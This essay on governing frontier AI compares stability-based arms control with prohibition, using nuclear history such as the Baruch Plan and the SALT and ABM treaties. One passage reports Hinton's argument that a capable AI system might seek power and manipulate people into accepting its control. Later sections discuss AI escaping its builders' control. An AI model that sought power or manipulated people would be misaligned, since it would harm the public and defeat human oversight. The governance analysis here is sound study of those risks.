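# Stability or prohibition: two aims for governing frontier AI

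## Arms control, disarmament and the two aims of AI governance

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Private companies build most of it, and the United States and China lead its development. Governments, researchers and AI companies have proposed many plans for keeping these systems from causing a catastrophe. Some aim at stability management, which accepts that several rivals will keep building and tries to keep their competition from ending in disaster. Others aim at prohibition, which would forbid a class of AI systems either permanently or until the world meets stated conditions. Nuclear strategists had a similar argument around 1960 about arms control versus disarmament, and writers on AI have borrowed heavily from it.

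### The technology and the two dangers

Compute means the chips that train and run AI systems and the calculations those chips perform. Training a frontier system takes a great deal of compute, and chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, sell and house, so governments looking for something to count tend to start with chips. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, compares tracking chips to tracking weapons-grade uranium or plutonium.

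Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. One possible route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that do the same. If this cycle ran fast enough, a developer a few months ahead might gain a lead that nobody could close.

Most of the plans respond to one or both of two dangers. The first is loss of control over AI. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI scientist who left Google in 2023 to speak more openly about the risks, has given a well-known argument that this could happen. AI systems complete tasks by pursuing sub-goals, and power helps with almost any task, so a capable system has a reason to seek power. Hinton thinks such a system might manipulate people into accepting its control without their noticing. McNamara, who reports the argument, adds that other experts see little hard evidence for it and worry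 more about problems such as a malfunction in AI that runs national infrastructure.

The second danger is that one actor gains overwhelming power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes one way this could happen. A US government project builds superintelligence first, and the advantage lets the US quash competing projects and perhaps force other countries into a regime that it leads. Another state, or in principle a company, could try the same thing.

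Measures that reduce one danger can increase the other. Concentrating AI development in a single careful project leaves fewer places where a system might slip out of control, but it gives whoever runs the project enormous power. Spreading development among many groups guards against that concentration of power, but it means trusting every one of them to be careful.

### Arms control without disarmament

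Disarmament is the reduction or abolition of weapons as an end in itself. Robert Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991) that most people in the 1950s treated it as separate from military policy, or even opposed to it. Two books published in 1961 did much to change that: *Strategy and Arms Control*, by the Harvard economist Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, and *The Control of the Arms Race*, by Hedley Bull, who taught international relations in London.

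*Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) calls Schelling and Halperin's definition of arms control the most widely used. The definition begins from the claim that enemies have some military interests in common. Arms control therefore has three aims: to reduce the chance of a war that both sides would regret, to make any war that does occur smaller and less violent, and to hold down the costs and risks of the arms competition.

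None of those aims requires fewer weapons. Schelling's *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), a reprint of an essay from 1960, argues that rivals might do best to negotiate for more arms, fewer arms or different kinds of arms, and that the result could cost more than what they had before. Missile submarines, for example, are hard for an enemy to find and destroy, so a country that relies on them can wait in a crisis. An arms controller might welcome both superpowers buying more submarines, while a disarmer would consider that a failure.

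Schelling also thought that this kind of cooperation didn't require trust. Ancient despots who hated each other exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass, and modern governments could look for equivalents.

Bull came to similar views by studying disarmament. In 1956 he went to work for Philip Noel-Baker, a British politician who campaigned for general disarmament, and read the records of the disarmament conferences of the 1930s. The major states had never come close to agreeing, and Bull saw little reason to expect better. He defined arms control as "restraint internationally exercised upon armaments policy", which Krepon (2012) quotes in *Hedley Bull*. The restraint could apply to the number of weapons, their type, where they are deployed or how armies use them. Bull's aims overlapped with Schelling and Halperin's, but he added a moral one because he thought preparing for war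 was itself wrong. He also put more weight on politics than they did. He argued that arms races grow out of political conflicts and fade with them, and that no technical arrangement can stop a state from changing its mind later.

Committed disarmers dismissed arms control as an illusion and kept calling for general and complete disarmament, according to the reference site American Foreign Relations. Schelling conceded that a stable standoff was "a poor second best" to a peaceful world without arms. But he thought institutions able to disarm the world and keep it disarmed could probably also prevent war in a world with arms, so it seemed to him a double standard to call disarmament achievable and an armed peace impossible.

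Schelling's other argument concerned what writers on AI would now call breakout, a party's rapid move from compliance to the forbidden capability. A little cheating matters little when both sides hold large arsenals, but it could be decisive when both hold almost none, and a new arms race from that low level might be more violent than the old one. Schelling thought that Americans had stayed calm about the first Soviet satellite in 1957 because their existing arsenal was big enough to absorb a surprise. Breakout is a serious problem for any ban, including a ban on AI. Whether it favours letting AI rivals build is less clear, because nobody has identified a level of AI capability that would let a country withstand a rival's sudden lead, as a large nuclear arsenal did.

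The term "arms control" has broadened since 1961. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, use it to cover blocking access to a technology, outright bans, limits on numbers, and rules about use in war. The course unit *Theoretical foundations* adds that some arms control aims to protect human beings and has little to do with stability. In the narrower sense, which keeps the contrast with disarmament clear, arms control is cooperation between rivals to make their weapons less likely to cause war or do damage, without necessarily removing them.

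### What stability means

Arms controllers of Schelling's school aimed for strategic stability. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, complains that its advocates have never agreed on one definition, and that some governments stretch the term to cover almost any peaceful situation. The narrow definition has two parts.

Crisis stability exists when neither side gains by striking first. Two countries whose missiles are on hidden submarines have it, since each can wait out a false alarm and still retaliate. Without it, one side may attack only because it thinks the other is about to. Instability more often leads to steps short of war. Acton recounts that in August 1978 two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast, and the United States raised the alert at five bomber bases and then dispersed the planes.

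Arms-race stability exists when neither side gains by building more. In Schelling's example, each side feels safe as long as the other has no more than twice as many missiles. Both can stop at a modest number if each can see the other's total. Otherwise, each has to build for the largest arsenal it thinks the other might have. Verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, is therefore valuable even when the agreement bans nothing. Acton sees the two kinds of stability as addressing the same fear over different timescales. A state that worries about being struck first may fire within minutes, disperse its bombers within hours, or spend years building a bigger force.

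Both kinds usually rest on mutual vulnerability, meaning that each side can destroy what the other values. The United States and the Soviet Union were in this position once each could absorb a large nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. By 1969, when they began to negotiate limits on their forces, that capacity had become the accepted standard of stability, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Contemplating Strategic Stability*, and it later shaped the treaties of 1972. Oddly, this standard favors weapons that can hit cities but not missile silos, because they can punish an attacker but are little use for a first strike, and it makes defending one's own cities suspect.

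Jervis was sympathetic to the theory of stability but thought it too mechanical as an account of war. States mostly fight over territory, ideology and dominance, and he could find hardly any war that both sides would have called off as soon as it began. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* makes the same point with the early strategists' own favourite cases. Most historians now think deliberate political decisions did more than mobilisation timetables to cause the war in 1914, and Pearl Harbor followed months of American demands that everyone involved knew might lead to war. Strategists also describe a stability-instability paradox, in which two sides that dare not start a nuclear war may feel freer to start smaller ones. These are good reasons to doubt that stability alone keeps the peace, but they don't refute Acton's more modest claim that once relations have become dangerous for other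 reasons, it is better if nobody feels pressure to shoot first.

The theory fits the danger of a race to superintelligence much better than the danger of losing control of an AI system. Fear that a rival will get superintelligence first is close to the fear Schelling described, and it could push a developer to skip precautions or a state to attack a rival's data centres. Loss of control has no good nuclear counterpart, because missiles have no goals, and a balance between two governments doesn't directly address the risk of a system escaping its builder's control.

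### Four answers

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes four futures: a coordinated global halt, a US national project, private development with little government interference, and states holding one another back by threatening sabotage. It favours the halt. These futures are forecasts as much as proposals, and private development as usual would do little to address either danger. Proposals that do try to address them fall into four groups.

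| Answer | Who may build | What it forbids | Who enforces it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | Several rival states and their companies | A bid to leave the others far behind | The rivals, by threatening one another | No set date; it lasts while the threats are credible |
| Pacing | The developers already at work | Growth in capability above an agreed rate | Companies, regulators, or states that check one another's compute | When safeguards catch up, or a party leaves |
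| Prohibition | Nobody past a stated line; others may work below it | Systems past the line, and often the work that leads to them | The governments that join, through inspection and penalties | Never, or once stated conditions hold |
| International monopoly | One jointly controlled body | The same work by anyone else | The body's inspectors, with member states behind them | No set date; the members decide |

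Balance is the closest to Schelling's view of arms control. In its best-known version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would deter one another's bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage them. McNamara envisions a gentler version, in which the great powers adopt the same safety principles because each expects the others to reciprocate. Both versions mainly protect against one actor using AI to dominate the others. They protect against loss of control only indirectly, if rivals happen to stop reckless projects in time.

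Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. It is the least demanding option for developers, since they can all keep working, and it works only if someone can measure how fast capabilities are growing.

Prohibition, the aim of a draft treaty to forbid superintelligence, needs a line that everyone can recognise. Scharre and Lamberth find that simple rules, such as "no gas", have held up better than complicated ones. Schelling had similarly argued that rivals could more easily keep to a ban on all nuclear tests than to a list of permitted sizes and places. Such a line is harder to draw for AI, because no event as visible as a nuclear explosion marks the moment at which a system becomes too capable. Drafters therefore have to use proxies such as the amount of compute.

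An international monopoly is a prohibition with one exception, so the dangerous work continues, but without a race. It differs from a US national project, in which a single state would hold the monopoly, because control is joint. Bull would probably have disliked both. He opposed any central world authority, including Noel-Baker's strengthened United Nations, because he feared it would become too powerful and oppressive. He preferred several centres of power, even if that meant occasional wars. That preference is harder to defend if a single failure could be fatal.

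A pause, meaning a temporary halt to the development of more capable systems, is not in the table because it can serve either aim. When Schelling wrote in 1960, the nuclear powers had stopped testing without a signed agreement, each side holding off because the other did. Schelling counted this as arms control, and asked whether further tests would mostly produce safer retaliatory forces or better weapons for a surprise attack. If they would mostly produce safer retaliatory forces, testing might be more stabilising than stopping. Someone who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons could support the same moratorium as a first step, whichever kind of weapon further tests would produce.

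AI pauses and slowdowns have the same ambiguity, and the terms for ending them usually reveal more about their purpose than their length does. If developers stop for a year to install safeguards and then all resume, the pause serves stability. If they must stop until someone proves that superintelligence is safe, and no one knows how to prove it, the pause is a prohibition in practice. Similarly, one government may want a slowdown to keep rivals evenly matched, while another may want time to negotiate a ban.

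Critics of stability management worry about entrenchment, in which a regime meant to manage a danger makes it harder to remove. Many of them say that nuclear arms control did this. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* gives the charge some support, noting that some advocates of stability consider nuclear deterrence too important to peace to give up for disarmament. An AI regime that licensed several rivals to keep building might create companies, agencies and military plans that depend on the building, until stopping looked more dangerous than continuing. Or it might make the danger easier to remove, by keeping the rivals from disaster long enough to develop the inspections and habits of cooperation that a ban would need. A ban attempted without those could push the work into secret or collapse at the first breakout, though a ban that held would remove the danger instead of managing it. Judging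 which of these outcomes is most likely depends partly on what nuclear, biological and chemical weapons agreements did, and partly on whether AI resembles those weapons in the ways that mattered.

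## International monopoly: the Baruch Plan and a single world AI project

The first serious plan for an international monopoly was the Baruch Plan of 1946. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand control of dangerous atomic activities to a United Nations agency. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb three years later. Advocates of a single world AI project have drawn on the plan's design, while sceptics have cited its failure as a warning.

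### Why inspection would not be enough

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to control the technology. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired a committee to prepare the American position, and it gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, led the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. After seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

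The consultants started with the obvious idea of banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to check. They gave it up because producing atomic power and making bombs involve mostly the same steps. An inspector who finds a uranium mine or a reactor has to work out how its owner intends to use the product, and those intentions can change.

Inspection also had serious practical problems. The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked, probably including students. The consultants doubted that anyone good enough would want a job looking for evidence of bad faith. Inspectors who did no research themselves would also fall behind the people they were inspecting, and might not recognise a new kind of factory.

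But the consultants thought rivalry was the main problem. As long as countries ran their own plants, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme.

The proposal was for an Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium, run the plants that made bomb material and do all research on atomic explosives. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the law, whatever they said the ore was for, so inspectors could treat the mine itself as a warning without having to judge intentions. Doing its own research would also let the authority attract good scientists and keep up with new methods.

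Countries and companies could keep the safe activities, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine, operating small research reactors, and running power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed would be hard to turn into a bomb. They expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move, and wanted the international authority to keep redrawing it.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the Baruch Plan written partly for its lessons about AI, describes how the proposed international authority would have spread its nuclear plants among several countries so that no one country would be left with all of them if the arrangement broke down.

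Two technical assumptions behind the plan were wrong. Zaidi and Dafoe note that denaturing doesn't work the way the consultants believed. Uranium also proved much more common than anyone thought in 1946. By the 1950s, controlling the mines was no longer workable, according to Summerscales (2026) in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. So even if every country had signed, the authority would have needed a different bottleneck to control within about ten years.

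### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and made his own changes. He presented the revised plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

The change that drew most attention was Baruch's proposal to remove the veto for countries that broke the atomic agreement. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a country only if all five great powers agreed, so any of them could veto its own punishment. Baruch argued that there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

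Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would at first share only enough information for other countries to understand the proposal. It would release more once they had ratified a treaty and created the authority. It would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls were working and the punishments were in force.

One of the authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviets held only two cards in the negotiation: the Americans didn't know how far Soviet science had got or how much uranium the country had. Baruch was asking them to reveal both, after which the United States could decide whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Baruch was only partly responsible for it. Acheson's committee had already pointed out that the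 consultants' plan set no date by which the United States had to stop making bombs.

Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. A convention would first ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons, and all existing bombs would be destroyed within three months. Only then would countries consider how to enforce the ban, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history. Violators would answer to the laws of their own country, and the veto would stay. Since only the United States had any bombs, it would have had to disarm first, without assurance that no other country was building them.

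The two sides then spent months arguing about the veto, which probably mattered less than either admitted. Acheson and Wallace both pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to threaten war, and a vote in the Security Council would make little difference to that decision.

On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals. Peter Kihss (1946) reported in the *New York Herald Tribune* that the vote was ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the veto that Baruch wanted to remove, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains.

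### Why it failed

The simplest explanation for the plan's failure is that both sides negotiated in bad faith. Stalin was building a bomb throughout the talks, with the help of spies at Los Alamos. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations carefully without necessarily thinking that an agreement was possible or desirable. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Truman administration had lost any hope it had by mid-1946 and kept talking for propaganda. Oppenheimer later called Baruch's plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Bad faith explains why the talks had become a formality by the autumn, but not why both governments preferred an arms race to a deal.

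Sequencing would have been a problem even for honest governments, because any plan has to proceed in stages and each stage leaves somebody exposed. Baruch's order would have required the Soviets to reveal their uranium to a country that still had its bombs, while Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check on the Soviets. Zaidi and Dafoe think it would have been very hard to find an order that balanced these risks, particularly when the two sides disagreed about how strong each of them was.

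Others blame American secrecy. Henry Stimson, the wartime Secretary of War, had argued that nobody can hide facts of nature, and that trying would push the Soviets into building a bomb in secret. Oppenheimer complained that American politicians preached openness while guarding their own nuclear secrets. But American secrecy seems less likely to be the main cause, because Stalin's spies had already told him a good deal of what the Americans were hiding. Soviet secrecy was probably the bigger obstacle. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have opened Soviet territory to the only country with atomic bombs, which Soviet leaders saw as a fundamental risk.

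Many American officials didn't want to give up the bomb. The army had shrunk after the war and couldn't have stopped a Soviet invasion of Europe without the bomb. These officials also thought the American monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, said the Soviets would need another one to two decades to build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Two of the government's science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949.

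Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure was overdetermined, meaning it would have happened even without one of its causes. They doubt that better policymaking would have changed the result, and they warn against reading too much into a single case. Still, rivalry looks like the most important cause, because it made any order of steps seem dangerous and made inspectors look like spies.

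Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, asked why the fear of atomic destruction did so little to overcome that rivalry. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the abstract of his dissertation, which covers AI, the atomic negotiations and the treaty against biological weapons. Sears used the theory of securitization, in which leaders securitize an issue by persuading people that it threatens their survival and so justifies extraordinary measures. The threat is usually to their own nation. In macrosecuritization, it is to something much larger, in this case humanity.

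Sears argues that the two kinds of story compete. The great powers may agree on drastic measures if they come to see a technology as a threat to humanity, but if they see it mainly as a matter of national security, each will fear the others more than the technology. He thinks the outcome depends on how stable the balance of power is, which groups have influence at home, and what leaders personally believe about the threat.

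All three were unfavourable in 1946. The war had just shifted the balance of power, and the American military opposed international control. As for the leaders, Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb required extraordinary measures, according to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, the author's summary of *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears. Stalin seems never to have considered the idea.

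Both stories appear in Baruch's speech. He told the delegates that they represented the peoples of the world as well as their governments, and that the choice was between world peace and world destruction. But he also said that no country would give up a "winning" weapon unless it had more than words to reassure it. This second claim is about the United States, and it determined the order of the stages.

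Sears adds that rivalry depends partly on what leaders think they are protecting, which the other explanations miss. His theory is harder to use for prediction. A leader who fears a rival may also be right, as the Americans were when they suspected that Stalin was building a bomb. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, criticize scholars more generally for explaining such failures case by case, in ways that don't fit together.

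### The same idea for AI

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an AI counterpart to the atomic authority. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no settled definition but roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would forbid everyone else to train a model with more than a set amount of compute, and would order cloud companies to block any larger run.

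The MAGIC proposal suggested banning training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, which was strict even then. An order that President Biden signed the same month only required American companies to notify the government of runs above 10²⁶, a threshold one hundred times higher.

MAGIC's researchers would begin with models about as capable as the best in 2023 and try to build provably safe versions. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable ones. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough, so in practice the monopoly could become a ban that applied to MAGIC as well as everyone else.

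*Taking control* (2023) repeats the plan for MAGIC and promises that it would bring the most dangerous systems under democratic oversight. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) mentions other scholars who would put certain kinds of advanced development into a joint project focused on safety. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Emery-Xu and colleagues explicitly revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea in 2024, but the review finds that researchers mostly treat Baruch's failure as a warning.

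*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out the internal rules of a single project in much more detail. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a national project under the US government and takes no position on whether it would be a good idea, but an international body would need many of the same rules.

| | Atomic authority, as Baruch proposed it | MAGIC | US government project |
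|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the key resource | The authority controls uranium and runs the plants that make bomb material | The consortium alone trains large models, but cloud companies keep their data centres | The US government, possibly by taking over the compute that companies need |
| Who decides | Baruch gave no voting rule, but no state could veto punishment | The authors give no voting rule | A board of technical experts, which Congress empowers to refuse new training runs |
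| What outsiders may do | Research, medical uses and some power generation, under licence | Build narrow systems and models below the compute limit | Work below the frontier, if the government takes the compute |
| Who benefits | All countries, through peaceful uses and leased fuel | All member states, first from scientific discoveries and later from profits | Mainly the United States, with plans meant to leave rivals their sovereignty |

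The table shows that MAGIC leaves out the part of the 1946 plan that was supposed to make inspection easy. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme, an unauthorised uranium mine was illegal whatever its purpose. MAGIC would allow private data centres full of AI chips but prohibit using them for training runs above the limit, so inspectors would again have to find out what owners were doing with their equipment. The MAGIC paper's response is that cloud companies already track the size of the runs they host. That would help with ordinary customers, but much less with a government that owns its own data centres and wants to cheat. A closer copy of the 1946 plan would have the international body own the chips.

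MAGIC would also have to keep lowering the compute limit, as Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge, because more efficient methods let researchers build equally capable models with less compute. The monopoly would then cover models that more and more companies could afford to train. It would also be harder to enforce, because a small training run is easier to hide than a large one. The Baruch Plan of 1946 faced a similar problem as uranium became more common.

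### Too much power in one place

If only one body were allowed to build superintelligence, it might become stronger than the states that created it. Hausenloy and colleagues say that countries left out of the AI race would gain influence by joining such a body. But they don't say how members would vote, and each obvious rule has a problem. If every country had one vote, the United States and China would give up their lead to a majority that had contributed very little to it. Votes in proportion to money or compute would leave those two in charge and everyone else bound by a ban they couldn't change. A veto for each great power would let any of them stop the body from acting, which is what Baruch feared.

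The proposal would also let many countries take part in the ban but few in the most advanced research, for security reasons. That's understandable, but it means most members would have to trust the project's own account of its work. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, an article about Sears's ideas, ask in their subtitle whether such policies would safeguard humanity or globalise power.

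One reply is to divide the work physically, as the consultants of 1946 wanted. MAGIC considers a network of fewer than ten labs, each with its own scientific direction, instead of a single site. But a finished AI model is a file that can be copied, unlike a plutonium plant, so a country that took over one lab might get everything that mattered. The other reply is to divide authority inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse would give a board the power to refuse new training runs, set up internal audits and protect whistleblowers. She would also have officials prepare in advance for an attempt by insiders to seize power. These measures are sensible, but her version relies on American law, and an international project would need an equivalent that its strongest members couldn't ignore.

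### One project, one failure

A single project could also fail scientifically. The MAGIC paper acknowledges that a diversity of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and that centralising the work could hold back innovation. If everyone in the project shared a mistaken idea about how to control a superintelligence, there would be no rival lab to correct it.

Supporters can answer that a project without competitors can stop without being overtaken. Hastings-Woodhouse would let both technical staff and leaders call an emergency pause, and would require the project to make a positive case for safety before each new stage. She would also have separate teams try different approaches to the problem. This seems a fairly good answer to the scientific worry if the project has no competitors. But the project she proposes is national, so it might still be racing other countries.

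A single world AI project would be less effective against theft. As evidence that secrets can be kept, Hausenloy and colleagues cite the wartime Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people to build the American atomic bomb. It is a poor example, because Soviet spies obtained secrets from the project. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. He expected the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak even from a project as well guarded as Los Alamos, leaving rival teams close behind. The 1946 Baruch Plan could tolerate leaks better because knowledge was no use without uranium, whereas stolen AI ideas also reduce the amount of compute the thief needs.

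The consultants of 1946 insisted that a country such as the United States should still be relatively secure if their plan failed, and Baruch thought a seizure would leave the world some months to respond. But someone who seized an AI project could start using its best model at once. Even a small lead after a collapse might matter a great deal because, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, the value of better AI has no obvious ceiling.

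### Would the leader give up its lead?

None of this matters if the leading country refuses to join, as the United States in effect did when it put its own disarmament last. Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside, suggesting only that the United States and a few other countries could begin with bans at home, which might grow into a treaty. They cite as precedents the Manhattan Project, an agreement on drug patents, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. None of these gave one international body the sole right to a technology.

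In some ways the leading country has less to lose today, because the United States had the only atomic bombs in 1946 but in AI has only a lead over a serious competitor. But private companies now do most AI development, so a government would have to overrule its own industry as well as trust its rivals. There has also been no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima to persuade people, and Truman was only half persuaded even after Hiroshima.

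*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, concludes from the events of 1946 that states resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be in humanity's interest. It describes the loss as largely symbolic and recommends making it politically easier. This underestimates the problem, because a country that expects superintelligence to bring it lasting dominance wouldn't see giving it up as symbolic. It might agree if it thought nobody could control superintelligence, because then it would have no dominance to give up. The argument for an international monopoly therefore depends heavily on convincing the leading country of the danger of losing control, which is close to what Sears meant by making humanity the thing to protect.

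Hastings-Woodhouse suggests how a leader might keep that choice open. She thinks it is essential to stop autocratic states from using AI to dominate the world, and she expects a US project to try to build AGI first. But she wants the project to keep checking whether control is achievable, develop ways to verify an international agreement, and be ready to give up the race if the evidence is unfavorable. This would be difficult because the project would have to decide while it was ahead, when the temptation to continue would be greatest.

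One lesson of the episode, according to Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), is that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Governments did roughly this for atomic energy in 1957, when they created the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants but doesn't own them. Its record is mixed. Summerscales lists India and Pakistan among the countries that received peaceful nuclear help and later built bombs. But he also describes how satellites, air sampling and seismic sensors gradually made it possible to monitor nuclear activity from a distance, despite Soviet resistance to inspectors.

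The consultants of 1946 had none of those tools when they judged that inspection alone was hopeless. Their case for a monopoly rested on that judgement. Much of the case for MAGIC does too, since the proposal rejects checking AI systems only after they are built. If governments could reliably monitor large training runs from outside, they could enforce limits on AI without first agreeing on who should own it.

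## Nuclear arms control from the 1972 treaties to 2026

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could photograph each other's missile silos from space, so each could count the other's launchers without sending inspectors or taking over factories. This allowed them to agree in 1972 on the first limits on their long-range nuclear forces, and from then until February 2026 at least one such treaty was always in force. The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen by more than four-fifths since 1986, but nine countries still have them. Some critics argue that the treaties helped make nuclear weapons permanent. Others think the treaties weakened the United States while its rivals cheated.

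### Why limit defences?

In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson sent a secret letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. Johnson was under pressure to build missile defences and more missiles that could get through any Soviet defences. He wrote that if he did, the Soviet Union would feel it had to respond, and both countries would pay "colossal costs" without becoming much safer. In *No Losers*, George Perkovich traces the 1972 agreements to this letter.

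Kosygin wasn't persuaded at first. When he met Johnson that June, he said that defences save lives and that governments should limit offensive weapons instead. Most people would probably agree with him.

A simple example shows why the Americans didn't. Suppose each side has 100 missiles with one warhead each, and one side builds a defence that can stop 30 warheads. If the enemy fires all its missiles, 70 warheads still get through, so the defence doesn't save the country. But if the defended side strikes first and destroys 70 of the enemy's missiles in their silos, its defence can stop all 30 that remain. A modest defence is therefore most useful to a country that attacks first. An enemy that sees one being built has good reason to build more missiles, or to plan to fire them early.

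President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. Each side could defend two areas, its capital and one missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Two years later they reduced this to one area each. The treaty banned both sides from defending their whole country, and from developing or testing missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. Each side also promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check its compliance.

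The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States chose to defend a missile field in North Dakota, then shut those defences down within months of finishing them. Under the theory of stability, defending missiles is much less worrying than defending cities, because it preserves a country's ability to retaliate while leaving its cities exposed to retaliation.

### Ten warheads on one missile

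The two leaders also signed an interim agreement on offensive weapons, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced it. It froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States could keep 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600. Both could add launchers on submarines, up to a limit, if they retired older missiles. The Americans accepted the lower total partly because they had more bombers, which the agreement did not cover.

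It also left out warheads. Engineers had learned to put several on one missile and aim each at a different target, and the United States began to deploy these missiles in 1970. The negotiators had discussed a ban, but the Americans insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union, and the Soviet version of the ban would have allowed further testing, in which the Americans were ahead. Satellites could be used to count silos, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone.

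This omission mattered a great deal. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and one warhead has a 0.7 chance of destroying a silo. The table below compares a first strike when each missile carries one warhead and when each carries ten.

| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads on each side at the start | 100 | 1,000 |
| Missiles the attacker fires | 100 | 20 |
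| Warheads aimed at each silo | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of destroying each silo | 0.7 | 0.91 |
| Silos destroyed, on average | 70 | 91 |
| Warheads the attacker has left | 0 | 800 |
| Warheads the defender has left | 30 | 90 |

If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker fires all 100 of its missiles and the defender still has 30. If each carries ten, the attacker can aim two warheads at every silo using only 20 missiles. Each warhead has a 0.3 chance of missing, so the chance that both miss is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, and the attack destroys 91 of the 100 silos on average. The attacker then has 800 warheads left and the defender has 90.

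More generally, if each missile carries *m* warheads and the attacker aims *k* of them at each silo, one missile destroys *m*(1 − 0.3^*k*)/*k* silos on average. The attacker gains an advantage when this number is above 1. It is 0.7 for single warheads and 4.55 in the ten-warhead case. Two warheads per missile would be enough, since 50 missiles would destroy 70 silos on average if one warhead were aimed at each silo.

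Both sides have 100 launchers in every version of the example, so a freeze on launchers would permit every version. Because both sides can do the same calculation, each has a reason to fire first. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) describes the same pressure in real arsenals. Russia and the United States have said for decades that they must keep missiles on high alert to avoid losing them in their silos, and China is now developing a similar posture.

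The example exaggerates the temptation to strike first, which would still have been a terrible gamble. A defender might launch its missiles before the attack arrived, and 90 warheads would be enough to destroy dozens of cities. Both superpowers could also retaliate from submarines. But American officials worried for much of the late 1970s that large Soviet missiles could destroy their silos, and they used that worry to justify new weapons. The number of American strategic warheads (those on long-range missiles and bombers) roughly doubled in the 1970s. Henry Kissinger, who had run the American side of the negotiations, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what multiple warheads would mean.

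### From limits to cuts

Later agreements gradually filled the gap, as the next table shows.

| Agreement | Years in force | Main limits for each side | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | Two defended areas, later one, with 100 interceptors at each | The United States withdrew |
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–1977 | A freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | It expired, though both sides continued to observe it |
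| SALT II | Never; signed in 1979 | 2,400 launchers and bombers, with lower limits on those with multiple warheads | The United States stopped observing it in 1986 |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States withdrew, citing Russian cheating |
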